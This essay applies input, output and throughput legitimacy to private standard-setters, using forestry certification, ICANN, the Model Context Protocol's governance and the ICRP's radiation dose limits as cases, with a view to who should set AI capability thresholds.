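# Input, output and throughput legitimacy as tests of private standard-setters, and of the bodies that might fix AI risk lines

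## The three tests and how they apply to private rule-makers

Political scientists use three tests to judge a body's right to make rules for other people. Input legitimacy comes from the participation and representation of the people the rules affect. Output legitimacy comes from rules that solve those people's problems, and throughput legitimacy from the quality of the process between the two. Scholars developed the tests for democratic states and the European Union, and later applied them to private organisations that write rules on matters such as timber, accounting and internet protocols.

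The same issue now comes up with AI. Suppose a private body declares how much help with a biological weapon an AI model may give before its developer must hold back the release. Nobody elected the body and it has no police, so why should anyone accept its line? The developer could lose a product. People who would die in an attack could lose far more if the line is too loose, and vaccine researchers lose something if it is too tight. Several AI companies already draw such lines for their own models, and plans exist for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

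A private standard-setter is a non-state body that writes technical rules which others follow by choice, under market pressure or because a law refers to them. A risk line is a stated level of danger or exposure beyond which an activity must stop, change or gain extra safeguards, such as the yearly limit on a worker's radiation dose. An AI risk line that describes something a model is able to do is called a capability threshold. Unlike most technical standards, a risk line sets how much danger some people will bear so that they or others can gain something, a choice that scientific evidence can inform but not settle. A standard for the shape of a plug, by contrast, picks one of several workable designs, and most users care more that there is a single design than which one it is.

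Legitimacy has two meanings. Normative legitimacy is a body's right to make rules, judged by reasons. Perceived legitimacy is the belief of the people concerned that the body has that right. Black (2008), in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, separates the question of when people should regard a regulator as legitimate from when and why they do. People may accept a regulator because it serves their interests, because they approve of its aims or procedures, or because they cannot imagine an alternative. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber from well-managed forests, is accepted for more than one of these reasons. Consumers approve of its aims, and suppliers comply because those consumers buy certified wood. A survey can measure this acceptance but cannot show that it is deserved. Gombert and Ruehle (2024),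 in *Beyond Black and White*, see growing confusion between the two meanings in research on private rule-making schemes.

### Government by the people and for the people

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into input and output in 1970 and built a theory of the European Union on that division in a 1999 book. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) argues that people who believe a government is legitimate feel obliged to comply with its policies even when the policies hurt them and they could easily avoid the penalty. Without that belief, he says, a government either fails to govern or turns into a police state.

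Scharpf concludes from this that the need for legitimacy grows with the stakes. A policy that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off needs little justification, while one that cuts into life, liberty or property, or offends deep convictions, needs a lot. By that measure, a standard for the shape of a plug needs hardly any. An AI capability threshold for biological weapons affects some people's lives and other people's property, so the body that sets it owes both groups strong reasons.

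Input legitimacy, or government by the people, rests on trust that those who govern respond to what the governed want. Elections are the usual means. Scharpf argues that majority rule binds a minority only where people already see themselves as one political community, a demos. Even then, he says, nothing guarantees that voters or their representatives will aim at the common good. He doubts that public debate will weed out selfish arguments, as some theorists hope, because election campaigns are poorly suited to a search for truth.

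Output legitimacy, or government for the people, rests on trust that policies will solve the common problems of the governed. The institutions that support it include courts, central banks and regulatory agencies that are shielded from pressure by majorities. But each additional safeguard against abuse gives someone else a veto, and a government with many vetoes struggles to act. A standard-setter that requires near-unanimity before it tightens a risk line has the same difficulty.

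Scharpf thought the European Union had to rely on output legitimacy because it had too little input legitimacy. It had no government that voters could dismiss, and it lacked the strong common identity that would let a Danish or Portuguese minority accept defeat by a European majority. Scharpf explains that this caused little trouble for decades because the policies adopted had broad consent among the member governments and did not seem to damage interests that people felt strongly about.

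The political scientist Giandomenico Majone went further, arguing that if European rules only made markets more efficient, they would raise general welfare without hurting anyone much, and would need protection from politics rather than more democracy. Scharpf pointed to people who did lose. Opening monopoly services to competition helped many consumers but destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs. As the Union moved into environmental protection, workplace safety and consumer protection, conflicts between members became more visible, and so did doubts about its right to decide. Private standard-setters often defend themselves as Majone defended European rules, by calling their work merely technical. This defence holds as long as nobody loses much, but someone usually does when a rule concerns danger.

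Scharpf also denied that strong output legitimacy could fully make up for weak input legitimacy, or the reverse, though he accepted trade-offs between them. His treatment of independent agencies explains why. A central bank or a national regulator makes policy without facing voters, but a legislature has delegated its authority, set its purposes and means, and can reverse its choices or end its independence by ordinary law. A private standard-setter whose rules no statute mentions has no such delegated authority, so its legitimacy has to rest more on its claim to know best.

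### Throughput, and why it works in one direction

Scharpf's two tests concern what goes into a system of government and what comes out. Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, thought they overlooked what happens in between, so she added a third test, throughput legitimacy, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013). She adds governance *with* the people to government by and for the people. Here "the people" means the groups that officials deal with while they make policy. She divides throughput legitimacy into efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

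Efficacy means that the process runs competently under adequate rules. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, carefully distinguishes it from output legitimacy, since the two are easily confused. Whether a committee is well run or slow and muddled, the rule it produces may work or fail. Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to a forum that can question them and impose consequences. Transparency means that outsiders can see how the process works and what it decided. Accountability requires transparency but is not guaranteed by it, since a body can publish full minutes of its meetings and still answer to nobody. Inclusiveness and openness concern which organised interests gain access to the work, and whether business outweighs unions and public-interest groups among those taking part.

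Consultation of this kind counts as throughput rather than input, even when the same organisation takes part in both. For example, a trade union provides input when it presses members of parliament to ban a chemical, but takes part in throughput when it comments on an agency's draft exposure limit.

Schmidt's best-known claim is that throughput works asymmetrically. Input and output can offset each other to some extent, since good results may excuse thin participation, and people may put up with a mediocre policy that they chose. She argues that competent, open and accountable procedures cannot make up for bad results or missing participation, but that bad procedures discredit even good results and wide participation. Her main European example is the Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over nepotism and abusive contracts. One commissioner had signed a large contract for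 her own dentist to do research on HIV. The scandal overshadowed the Commission's real achievements in preparing the euro and the Union's enlargement, and it helped those who said that the Union was undemocratic. Schmidt reads Watergate the same way, with Richard Nixon's cover-up casting doubt on his whole policy record.

These cases are scandals, chosen because legitimacy collapsed. They show convincingly that the damage from bad process can spread, but they cannot show how little good process adds to legitimacy, because none of them involved good process. Schmidt also allows that better process may help after a violation. Researchers have since tested the claimed asymmetry in survey experiments. The claim is mostly about what the public notices, so someone who judges a standard-setter by reasons could still count a fair hearing in its favour even if most people never hear about it.

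Schmidt's claim is still useful as a warning. She worries that European officials assume correct procedure compensates for a lack of citizen participation or poor results. Private standard-setters have even more reason to assume this, because procedure is what they can most easily improve. A private body can adopt its own due process rules on notice, comment, voting, reasons and appeal at its next board meeting, but it cannot give itself an electorate that way.

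Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, later called throughput an umbrella concept covering several standards that need not occur together and can even conflict. Wider inclusion may add so many business representatives that the process becomes less fair, and greater openness about a committee's work may reveal how few people it let in. Schmidt and Wood therefore warn against treating the criteria as a checklist. They also accept much of a theoretical objection from other contributors to the same journal issue, that attention to procedure can crowd out the questions of who decides and with what result. They answer that throughput remains useful for criticism but never replaces input or output.

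Schmidt and Wood set efficacy aside in their analysis as a mainly technical matter. There is a good case for keeping it when the body being judged draws risk lines. If that body sets a capability threshold a year too late to stop a model, its process has failed, and the failure has consequences beyond the body itself.

They also argue that throughput is indispensable where political participation is remote or diffuse and a policy's results are indeterminate, particularly in the short term. This fits risk lines closely, except that doubt about the results can last much longer. If ten years pass without an attack, the line on biological weapons may have been right, much too strict, or irrelevant because nobody tried. The output is real but hardly anyone can observe it, whereas people can examine who drew the line, how, and with what knowledge. A standard-setter in this position will usually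 claim expert authority, saying that others should follow it because it knows more about the matter. That amounts to promising good output in place of giving evidence of it. Specialists in radiation protection have long disputed how much such a promise is worth.

### When the rule-maker is not a state

The tests assume conditions that private standard-setters lack. Voters can eventually remove a government that makes laws they dislike, and Mena and Palazzo (2012), in *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, point out that private schemes have no comparable setting. They study bodies in which companies and civil-society groups write rules together, usually on labour or the environment. Bernstein and Cashore (2007), in *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?*, attribute the spread of private rules to the absence of effective national and intergovernmental regulation.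 The strongest type in their account, "non-state market driven" governance, obtains compliance by tracking responsibly produced goods along the supply chain, so buyers do part of the work of state inspectors. Mena and Palazzo, drawing on Bernstein and Cashore, add that companies at first join only if they expect the benefits to exceed the costs.

A national parliament answers to a population with known borders. A transnational private regulator has no electorate, so it is not obvious whose participation counts. Black asks who such a regulator's principal is, meaning the party on whose behalf it acts, and finds no settled answer. The candidates include the members who pay for the body, the firms that follow its rules, those firms' customers, the people exposed to the danger and the governments that adopt the rules. All of them could claim to be its constituency, the people to whom it owes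 participation, good results or an account of its actions.

One way to decide who takes part is to include everyone affected. Mena and Palazzo borrow the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's definition, under which a decision affects people if it significantly conditions their options for action. The definition works tolerably well for a factory code. Applied to a threshold for AI help with a contagious bioweapon, it covers nearly everyone alive, which is too many people to include directly. Someone has to choose representatives, and people then dispute that choice. The EU Water Initiative, set up to improve water supply in sub-Saharan Africa, drew criticism for involving many European actors and too few African ones. Activists have accused the FSC of leaving out indigenous communities who live in the forests it certifies.

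Private standard-setting also changes how a bad rule-maker can be punished, because exit and non-adoption take the place of the vote. A citizen who dislikes a law can vote against the government but must obey in the meantime, whereas a company that dislikes a voluntary standard can decline to adopt it, leave the scheme or join a rival. As *Legitimacy and the competition for regulatory share* (Black, 2009) describes, non-state regulators without a legal monopoly therefore have to persuade others to comply, and may have to compete for their share of the regulating.

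The option to leave a scheme is a poor safeguard for many of the people its rules affect. A timber company can leave a forestry scheme, but a villager downstream of its logging was never a member. The same is true of anyone an AI-assisted attack might kill. Exit also gives the most influence to the firms whose conduct the rules are meant to restrain. A body that loses members each time it tightens a risk line has a constant incentive to keep that line loose.

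Competition between schemes need not always lower standards, though. Forestry had more than fifty certification schemes by the time Mena and Palazzo wrote. They compare the FSC, which campaigning groups and companies founded together, with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which the American Forest & Paper Association set up. At first, firms in the SFI checked themselves and reported privately to the association. After heavy criticism from environmental groups, the SFI gave social, environmental and economic interests equal weight on its board, began to accredit independent certifiers, and from 2010 required public disclosure of audit results. It took about ten years to nearly match the FSC on input legitimacy. Competition from the more demanding FSC helped, as did campaigners and customers who cared about the difference between the two schemes.

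Exit can also disappear once a law refers to a standard or every large customer insists on it. A firm then has little real choice, and the argument that nobody has to follow the rule becomes much weaker. People outside the firm never had that choice.

A private standard-setter needs acceptance from several groups that want different things, which Black calls legitimacy communities. Firms tend to trust a board of their peers or technical experts. Campaigners, and often governments, want a wider range of representatives. A seat given to satisfy one group may make another lose confidence in the body, and Black doubts that any regulator can satisfy everyone. A regulator may well ignore the groups whose support it doesn't need. A body that depends on companies to adopt its risk line can most easily do without the public's support, at least until something goes wrong.

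Kruuse, Tangbæk and colleagues, in *Navigating Input and Output Legitimacy in Multi-stakeholder Initiatives*, likewise see a potential tension between broad representation and results. Mena and Palazzo describe how, in the 1990s, companies, unions, universities and campaign groups negotiated the code of the Fair Labor Association, an American body concerned with factory conditions. They could not agree on living wages or on freedom of association in China, and the unions and some of the campaign groups walked out. A narrower group might have agreed sooner, but its code might not have protected workers better.

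Bodies that try to please everybody can fare worse still. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, repeatedly changed its membership and procedures in response to critics, and one scholar whom Black cites concluded that it ended up with little legitimacy in anyone's eyes. Black also reports the lawyer Michael Froomkin's view that ICANN is a legitimate body for technical coordination but not for broader policy, because its decisions are closed and participation is limited. Similarly, engineers may well be the right people to decide how to measure whether an AI model can design a pathogen, but not how much of that ability the public should live with.

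Dividing the work among organisations makes accountability harder still. One may write a standard, another may test compliance with it, and a third may punish breaches. Black observes that it is awkward to blame the author for lax enforcement, or the enforcer for a rule it did not write.

Mena and Palazzo break the two older tests, input and output, into criteria for private schemes. The input criteria are inclusion, procedural fairness, willingness to seek consensus, and transparency. The output criteria are coverage (how many of the relevant firms the rules bind), efficacy (whether the rules fit the problem), and enforcement. They separate inclusion from fairness because a group can take part in a scheme and still have no say in its decisions. The Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds, for instance, consults companies and civil-society groups, but only governments decide.

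In the forestry comparison, Mena and Palazzo rate the FSC higher than the SFI on output, partly because it covered 131 million hectares at the beginning of 2011 and the SFI covered 72 million. But these figures measure adoption, and a scheme can cover a great deal of forest without protecting it. Their evidence on efficacy includes greater changes in environmental management under the FSC, but also its more frequent meetings and greater consultation with local communities, which are evidence about process. Anyone applying such a checklist to private bodies can easily substitute adoption and procedure for the harm a rule prevented, because they are much easier to record.

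Mena and Palazzo's terms only partly match Schmidt's. They count transparency and procedural fairness as input, while Schmidt would put both under throughput. They also use "efficacy" to mean how well a rule fits the issue, whereas she uses it to mean how well the process is run. Schmidt's scheme has an advantage for judging private standard-setters because it separates the power to decide from the chance to comment. Votes, seats and appointments count as input and hearings on a draft count as throughput, so a body can't pass off a generous comment period as representation.

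### Technical bodies under the tests

Scholars have already applied these ideas to engineering standards. Iverson (2006), in *Promoting legitimacy in technical standardization*, argued that even voluntary standards for information and communication technology (ICT) need some kind of democratic legitimacy, and noticed that the organisations writing them tended to focus on output. The legal scholar Olia Kanevskaia (2023) wrote a book on the committees whose specifications let phones and networks work together. Its chapter *Legitimacy of ICT Standardization* treats Schmidt's three-part scheme as the most relevant for such standards and derives four working principles from it: participation, transparency, reason-giving and review. Kanevskaia concludes that standards bodies need more flexibility to keep up with technology, and clearer processes with outside oversight to meet their legal duties,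 but acknowledges that these aims are in tension.

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, October 2026) applies the tests to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format through which AI agents connect to outside tools. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. By February 2026 some 70,000 servers offered tools through it, a scale that the early internet took about two decades to reach.

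The gift changed who decides less than one might expect. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, have final authority over the protocol, and only they may propose changes to its governance. The foundation's charter limits the top tier of membership to eight companies, and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI hold all eight places. Each appoints one member of the governing board. The next tier shares a single seat, and the lower tiers have none. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter for the first three years.

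On input, Bucknall and colleagues credit MCP with openness to outside contributors but criticise the cap and the restricted board. On throughput, anyone can follow the protocol's development in public, but the wider community cannot remove its leaders. They make no judgement on output, though they allow that concentrated control might improve security because a few people could push protective features through. If Schmidt is right, distrust of the process could undermine even that gain.

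Bucknall and colleagues contrast MCP with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains most of the internet's basic protocols. Ten randomly selected contributors appoint people to many of its leadership posts, and a similar committee can remove those appointees. Bucknall and colleagues do not present the task force as a model of democracy. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of its drafts, and companies pay employees to take part full-time. Random selection has still given ordinary contributors some power over the leadership, and MCP's contributors have no comparable power.

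MCP also shows how the option of leaving a standard can weaken. Anyone unhappy with the protocol may copy its code and start a rival version. But Bucknall and colleagues think a direct competitor is probably no longer feasible, because the companies that might back one already support MCP. A right to leave also wouldn't help people who never contributed to the protocol but whose data passes through the agents that use it.

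Decisions about the protocol allocate risk, although the protocol is not itself a risk line. In April 2026 OX Security disclosed that MCP passes commands to the operating system unchecked when it starts local servers, so an attacker who can alter a configuration file may run any program. Anthropic answered that the design assumes trusted configurations and that application developers must supply the safeguards. That division of labour may be defensible, but a company that helped to write the rules decided who bears the risk, and the people who bear it had no vote.

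The questions below follow Schmidt's division. "Affected people" includes those exposed to the danger as well as the firms that must comply.

| Test | Questions for a standard-setter |
|---|---|
| Input | Who are the affected people, and who decided that? Which of them hold votes or seats, and who appoints and pays the rest? Can those who object refuse the rule at a bearable cost? |
| Throughput: efficacy | Does the body have the competence to do the work, and does it finish in time to matter? |
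| Throughput: accountability | Which forum can demand reasons from the body, and what can that forum do if the reasons are bad? |
| Throughput: transparency | Can outsiders see the evidence, the drafts, the interests of the members and the grounds for the decision? |
| Throughput: inclusiveness and openness | Who gets a hearing during the work, and do the regulated firms outweigh everyone else? |
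| Output | Does the rule reduce the harm, and for whom? How many of the relevant firms follow it, and who checks? If the line were wrong, how would anyone find out? |

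## Radiation dose limits: can expertise justify a private body in fixing a number?

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends how much radiation a power-station worker, a hospital radiographer or a member of the public may receive in a year. Most governments have put its limits into law. Yet ICRP is a charity registered in England and Wales, with five full-time paid staff and a yearly income of little more than a million Canadian dollars. No treaty created it, and voters cannot remove its members. Governments follow it because its members understand radiation. It also has better evidence of harm than most bodies that draw risk lines, so if expert authority can justify a private risk line anywhere, it should do so here.

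### From a radiologists' committee to national law

The Second International Congress of Radiology set up the body in 1928 as the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee, and it took its present name in 1950. Early users of X-rays and radium had suffered burns and cancers, so at first the rules mainly protected the profession that wrote them. As nuclear energy spread, the limits came to cover people outside that profession, including reactor crews and eventually the public.

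ICRP states its limits in sieverts, which measure dose weighted for the biological harm it is likely to do. The average American receives about 6.2 millisieverts (mSv, thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural and man-made sources (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). The yearly limit for workers fell by about two-thirds between 1934 and 1950, and by about two-thirds again by 1958, when it reached 50 mSv. ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) give this history and cut the limit again, to 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The limit for the public is 1 mSv a year, excluding natural background and medical treatment.

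A Main Commission of a chair and up to twelve others governs ICRP and approves its reports. ICRP (2025) calls it a "self-perpetuating board", because the sitting members elect the next ones. Of the thirteen members named for the 2025 to 2029 term, eight come from Europe, four from East Asia and one from the United States. Committees and task groups do most of the drafting. ICRP (2025) counted 426 members in all at the end of 2024, only nine of them from Africa. Members join by invitation, as individual experts, for four-year terms.

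Voluntary contributions supplied 79% of ICRP's regular income between 2016 and 2020, and sales of its publications supplied the other 21%. Governments, industry, agencies and foundations all contribute, on the explicit understanding that they get no influence over ICRP's programme or its choice of members. ICRP doesn't pay its members, so their employers presumably bear much of the cost of their time. Some of those employers are public agencies. In 2007 the chair worked for Sweden's radiation regulator and the vice-chair for Britain's Health Protection Agency. Although ICRP is legally private, the people who write its advice and the people who receive it overlap a good deal.

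ICRP's recommendations reach workers in several steps. A United Nations scientific committee reviews the evidence on radiation and health, and ICRP draws on that review and other sources for its recommendations. The International Atomic Energy Agency then writes them into its Basic Safety Standards. The European Union turns them into a directive, which member states must put into national law. Other countries work from the agency's standards or directly from ICRP's recommendations. ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) claim that virtually all national rules on radiation protection are based on its advice. Some countries also hold their own consultations. In Britain, the Health Protection Agency (HPA) put twenty-five questions to the public before settling its advice on how the country should apply the 2007 recommendations.

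Governments can reject ICRP's limits, as the United States did when it kept its worker limit at 50 mSv after ICRP moved to 20. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule proposed in July 2026, attributes this to regulatory experience. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) gives a more mundane reason, that the country had just finished a long revision of its rules and did not want to reopen them. The regulator's staff later proposed moving closer to ICRP, but in 2012 the commissioners told them not to work on a lower worker limit. A request for comments in 2014 drew mostly opposition, largely from people who doubted that the safety benefits justified the cost. The regulator abandoned the project in 2016.

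### Working the number through

The risk at a dose limit is the dose multiplied by a risk coefficient, the added chance of harm per sievert. In 1990, ICRP put the coefficient for fatal cancer at 4% per sievert for adult workers and 5% for the whole population, which includes children. This calculation assumes a linear no-threshold model, in which the added risk is proportional to the dose, however small the dose.

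For a worker at the limit, the chance that one year's exposure will eventually cause a fatal cancer is 1 in 1,250 (0.04 × 0.020 sieverts = 0.0008). For a member of the public, it is 1 in 20,000 (0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005). The cancer often comes decades later, so these are not the chances of dying in that year.

| Who | Yearly limit | Coefficient | Risk from one year at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
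| Workers, ICRP | 20 mSv (five-year average) | 4% per sievert | 1 in 1,250 |
| Workers, United States | 50 mSv | 4% per sievert | 1 in 500 |
| Public | 1 mSv | 5% per sievert | 1 in 20,000 |

In 2007 ICRP used a broader measure called detriment, which combines cancer and heritable disease, weighted for severity. It came to around 5% per sievert. A coefficient of 4% to 6% gives a yearly risk between 1 in 1,250 and about 1 in 830 for workers, and between 1 in 25,000 and about 1 in 17,000 for the public.

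Someone who received 20 mSv in each of 47 working years would accumulate nearly one sievert and have about a 3.6% chance of dying from it, after allowing for other causes of death. For the public, the American regulator calculates that a lifetime at 1 mSv a year raises the risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. Multiplying 70 years of that dose by a risk of 5% per sievert gives the same increase of 0.35 percentage points.

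The coefficient is a scientific estimate based mainly on survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. Among them, deaths and illness from solid cancers rise in proportion to dose down to roughly 100 milligrays (about 100 mSv for that kind of radiation). At lower doses the effect is too small to distinguish from ordinary cancers. If 10,000 workers each receive 20 mSv in one year, the coefficient implies eight extra deaths, against about 2,000 from cancers they would have had anyway. Later studies of large groups of nuclear workers tend to support some risk at low doses, but nobody can observe the eight deaths directly.

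This arithmetic does not establish that a risk of 1 in 1,250 is tolerable. ICRP acknowledged in 1990 that its framework had to include social as well as scientific judgements, because it wanted to protect people without unduly restricting useful activities that expose them to radiation. The reasons it gave for its limits are mostly social.

In 1977 ICRP compared radiation work with other jobs and judged it acceptable if its average death rate was no higher than in industries generally regarded as safe. By 1990 it had lost confidence in that comparison, because accident rates are averages over a whole industry while a dose limit applies to an individual, and because industrial safety keeps improving. It therefore estimated the consequences of several trial doses, from 10 to 50 mSv in every working year. The estimated lifetime chance of a radiation death was 8.6% at 50 mSv and 3.6% at 20 mSv,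 where those who died would lose about thirteen years of life on average. ICRP judged that the total dose over a working life should not exceed about one sievert, and described the limit as the border between the unacceptable and the merely tolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had suggested in 1988 that a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most any worker should have to face, which is close to ICRP's result.

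For the public limit, ICRP relied on a comparison with natural radiation. Natural sources other than radon give people about 1 mSv a year, and at least twice that at high altitude or on some kinds of rock. An extra millisievert is therefore within the range that people already live with. But the comparison can't settle whether the limit is acceptable, since people may accept a risk from the ground under their village and still object when a company adds the same amount.

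The history of the worker limit shows that the risk treated as tolerable has changed, as well as the science. In 1977 the estimated risk of fatal cancer was about 1.25% per sievert, so a year at the old limit of 50 mSv seemed to carry a risk of 1 in 1,600. By 1990 longer follow-up of the bomb survivors and better estimates of their doses had raised the estimate for workers to 4% per sievert. ICRP cut the annual limit to 20 mSv, but because the estimated risk per sievert had more than tripled, a worker at the new limit faced a slightly higher estimated risk than ICRP had believed it was allowing in 1977. Keeping the risk at the 1977 level would have required a limit of about 16 mSv.

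In 2007 ICRP kept both limits, saying that the overall risk estimate had hardly changed. It now described them as the maximum doses that regulators would accept in planned situations. This is a weak justification, because regulators had largely taken their idea of an acceptable dose from ICRP. Each can cite the other's judgment, so it is hard to find anyone who decided that a risk of 1 in 1,250 was tolerable.

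### Knowing better and having the right to decide

Giandomenico Majone made the best-known general case for handing technical questions to independent experts. In *Regulating Europe* (1996) and related work, he argued that elected politicians lack the knowledge for such questions and, more importantly, cannot commit themselves to long-term policies. A government facing an election may loosen a rule whose benefits will appear only in twenty years. An independent body with a narrow task and a professional reputation to protect can keep such a rule in place. Majone also wanted these bodies to be controlled through clear objectives set by law, published reasons, review by courts and scrutiny by other professionals.

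Radiation fits this argument well, since the cancers come decades after the dose and loosening the limits in any single year would go unnoticed. A recent test came in May 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model as part of a plan to expand US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The regulator looked for a safe threshold but found no scientific consensus on one, and it kept the linear model as the basis for its limits because no alternative was ready for use. Shared expert opinion, including ICRP's, had made it difficult for a government in a hurry to change the estimate.

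The order also targeted the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which requires operators to reduce doses below the limits where they reasonably can. On this point the regulator gave way and proposed removing the principle from its rules. One can dislike that decision and still think an elected government had more right to make it than to declare low doses harmless. A president has a mandate to decide how much to spend on reducing a small risk, which is a question of priorities, but not to decide whether low doses cause cancer.

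Majone's own limits on the argument support the same conclusion. He wanted elected politicians to keep decisions that take from some people and give to others. On that view, experts should set a coefficient. A worker limit is harder to place, because the worker bears the risk while the employer and its customers get much of the benefit. He would probably answer that a legislature can keep the final say without doing the calculation itself, and that independent experts may protect unorganised people better than a parliament that industry lobbies. The second point has force. When the American regulator asked for views on its rules in 2014, most of the replies opposed change, and people who might develop a cancer in 2050 were in no position to organise a response.

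The philosopher David Estlund raised a different difficulty in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He argued that even if someone knows better than others what should be done, it does not follow that the others must obey. A doctor can be right about a patient's treatment and still have no right to impose it. Estlund held that authority over others needs a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept, and that people can reasonably disagree about who the wise are. Any group chosen as experts may share biases from its background, and outsiders may suspect this without being able to prove it.

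ICRP can answer that it only gives advice, which is legally correct. Its 1990 recommendations say that others may wish to reach their own conclusions, and the United States did so for its workers. In practice, regulators have to explain themselves if they depart from ICRP's advice but usually not if they copy it, so they are under some pressure to follow it. A Spanish or Polish nuclear worker is subject to a 20 mSv limit because of an EU directive, and probably few of the ministers who agreed to it had argued over whether 1 in 1,250 was the right risk.

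Estlund's objection has much less force against the coefficient. The coefficient is an estimate, which people believe or doubt rather than obey, and experts' superior knowledge is a good reason to believe it. But leaving the estimate to experts and the choice to the public does not settle the matter.

### Values inside the estimate

Some philosophers of science have long denied that scientific judgments can be neatly separated from value judgments. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

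Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) to decisions scientists make well before they reach a conclusion. Her main example was a study of rats fed dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who fears missing a real danger more than prompting needless regulation will call a borderline slide cancerous.

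ICRP's coefficient depends on several decisions of this kind. The data come mostly from people who received a high dose at once, and cells may repair damage better when the dose is low or slow. ICRP therefore divides the risk of solid cancers by two at low doses. A committee of the American National Academies chose 1.5 in 2006, and other specialists doubt there should be any reduction. ICRP also averages over men and women and over all ages, although the same dose puts a girl at higher risk than a middle-aged man. In 1990 it counted hereditary harm in all later generations, while its 2007 estimate stops at the second. It had scientific reasons for stopping there, since projections further ahead rest on shaky assumptions, but the change also affects whose harm is counted.

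ICRP's risk coefficient includes a policy judgment about whether it is worse to overstate or understate the harm, and ICRP has been fairly open about this. In 1990 it wrote that it used neither the most pessimistic nor the most optimistic reading of the data, and aimed for estimates unlikely to understate the harm. The American regulator likewise adopted the linear model in 1991 "as a policy matter", because nobody had firmly established what very low doses do.

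Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, pointing out that a reported probability is itself a claim someone has accepted on limited evidence. Jeffrey's advice is still useful, because a published range lets outsiders see how much depends on each judgement. Douglas thinks values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not replace evidence, so they do not make the science arbitrary.

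The split still seems to hold as a matter of degree. Without the division by two, the estimated risk at the worker limit would nearly double, from 1 in 1,250 to about 1 in 650. Views on tolerable risk differ far more. Pappas reports that America's Occupational Safety and Health Administration regards one death per 1,000 workers as a significant risk, and that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health advises reducing exposures that cause more than one extra cancer per 10,000. A working life at ICRP's limit implies about 36 deaths per 1,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because the American benchmarks are levels at which a risk deserves attention, not ceilings, and very few workers spend a career at the limit. Even so, the gap is at least thirty-six-fold, and radiobiology cannot close it.

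### Competence joined to accountability

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) offers a standard that avoids choosing between expertise and democracy. It deals mainly with bodies that states create, such as the World Trade Organization, where a worldwide electorate isn't possible. Under this standard, an institution must have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustice, do more good than any feasible alternative, and live up to its own stated aims and procedures. Since outsiders can't easily check any of this, the institution must also give them usable information and reasons, and let them challenge its goals and the terms on which it is held accountable.

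ICRP does well on several of these points. Without it, each country would have to produce its own limits, and small countries would probably copy a large one. Democratic states have kept using its advice for decades, and the American refusal shows that their consent is more than a formality. Some outsiders also know enough to challenge it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency ran seven international workshops on the drafts of the 2007 recommendations and produced four detailed assessments of them.

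ICRP does less well on accountability. Individual governments can decline a recommendation, but no outside forum can send it back to ICRP or replace the people who wrote it. England's charity regulator can look into ICRP's finances and the conduct of its trustees, but it has no role in deciding what dose is tolerable.

ICRP could become more accountable without having governments appoint its Main Commission. A defender of ICRP might say that more accountability would let in the pressures that independence keeps out, since a country with reactors to build would want its own people on a Commission that governments appointed. Buchanan and Keohane don't require appointments or elections, however. ICRP could meet much of their standard by publishing the yearly risk behind each limit, the other limits it considered and its reasons for rejecting them, in terms that a trade union could argue with.

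### ICRP on the three tests

ICRP has weak input legitimacy. Its members choose their successors, and neither nuclear workers nor people who live near reactors have a vote or appoint anyone. This mattered less in 1928, because radiologists were writing rules largely for radiologists. Today ICRP's advice affects everyone, and they are represented only through the governments that adopt or decline it.

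Self-selection also makes it harder to dismiss the charge that ICRP is too close to the nuclear sector. Karl Morgan, an American physicist who had served on it for years, later became one of its sharpest critics on this point. ICRP accepts donations from industry, and in October 2024 it held a joint workshop with the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Other critics think ICRP exaggerates the danger of radiation. In 2015, petitioners asked the American regulator to double the worker limit and raise the public limit to the same level, on the theory that low doses are good for people. The regulator refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported the theory as a basis for regulation.

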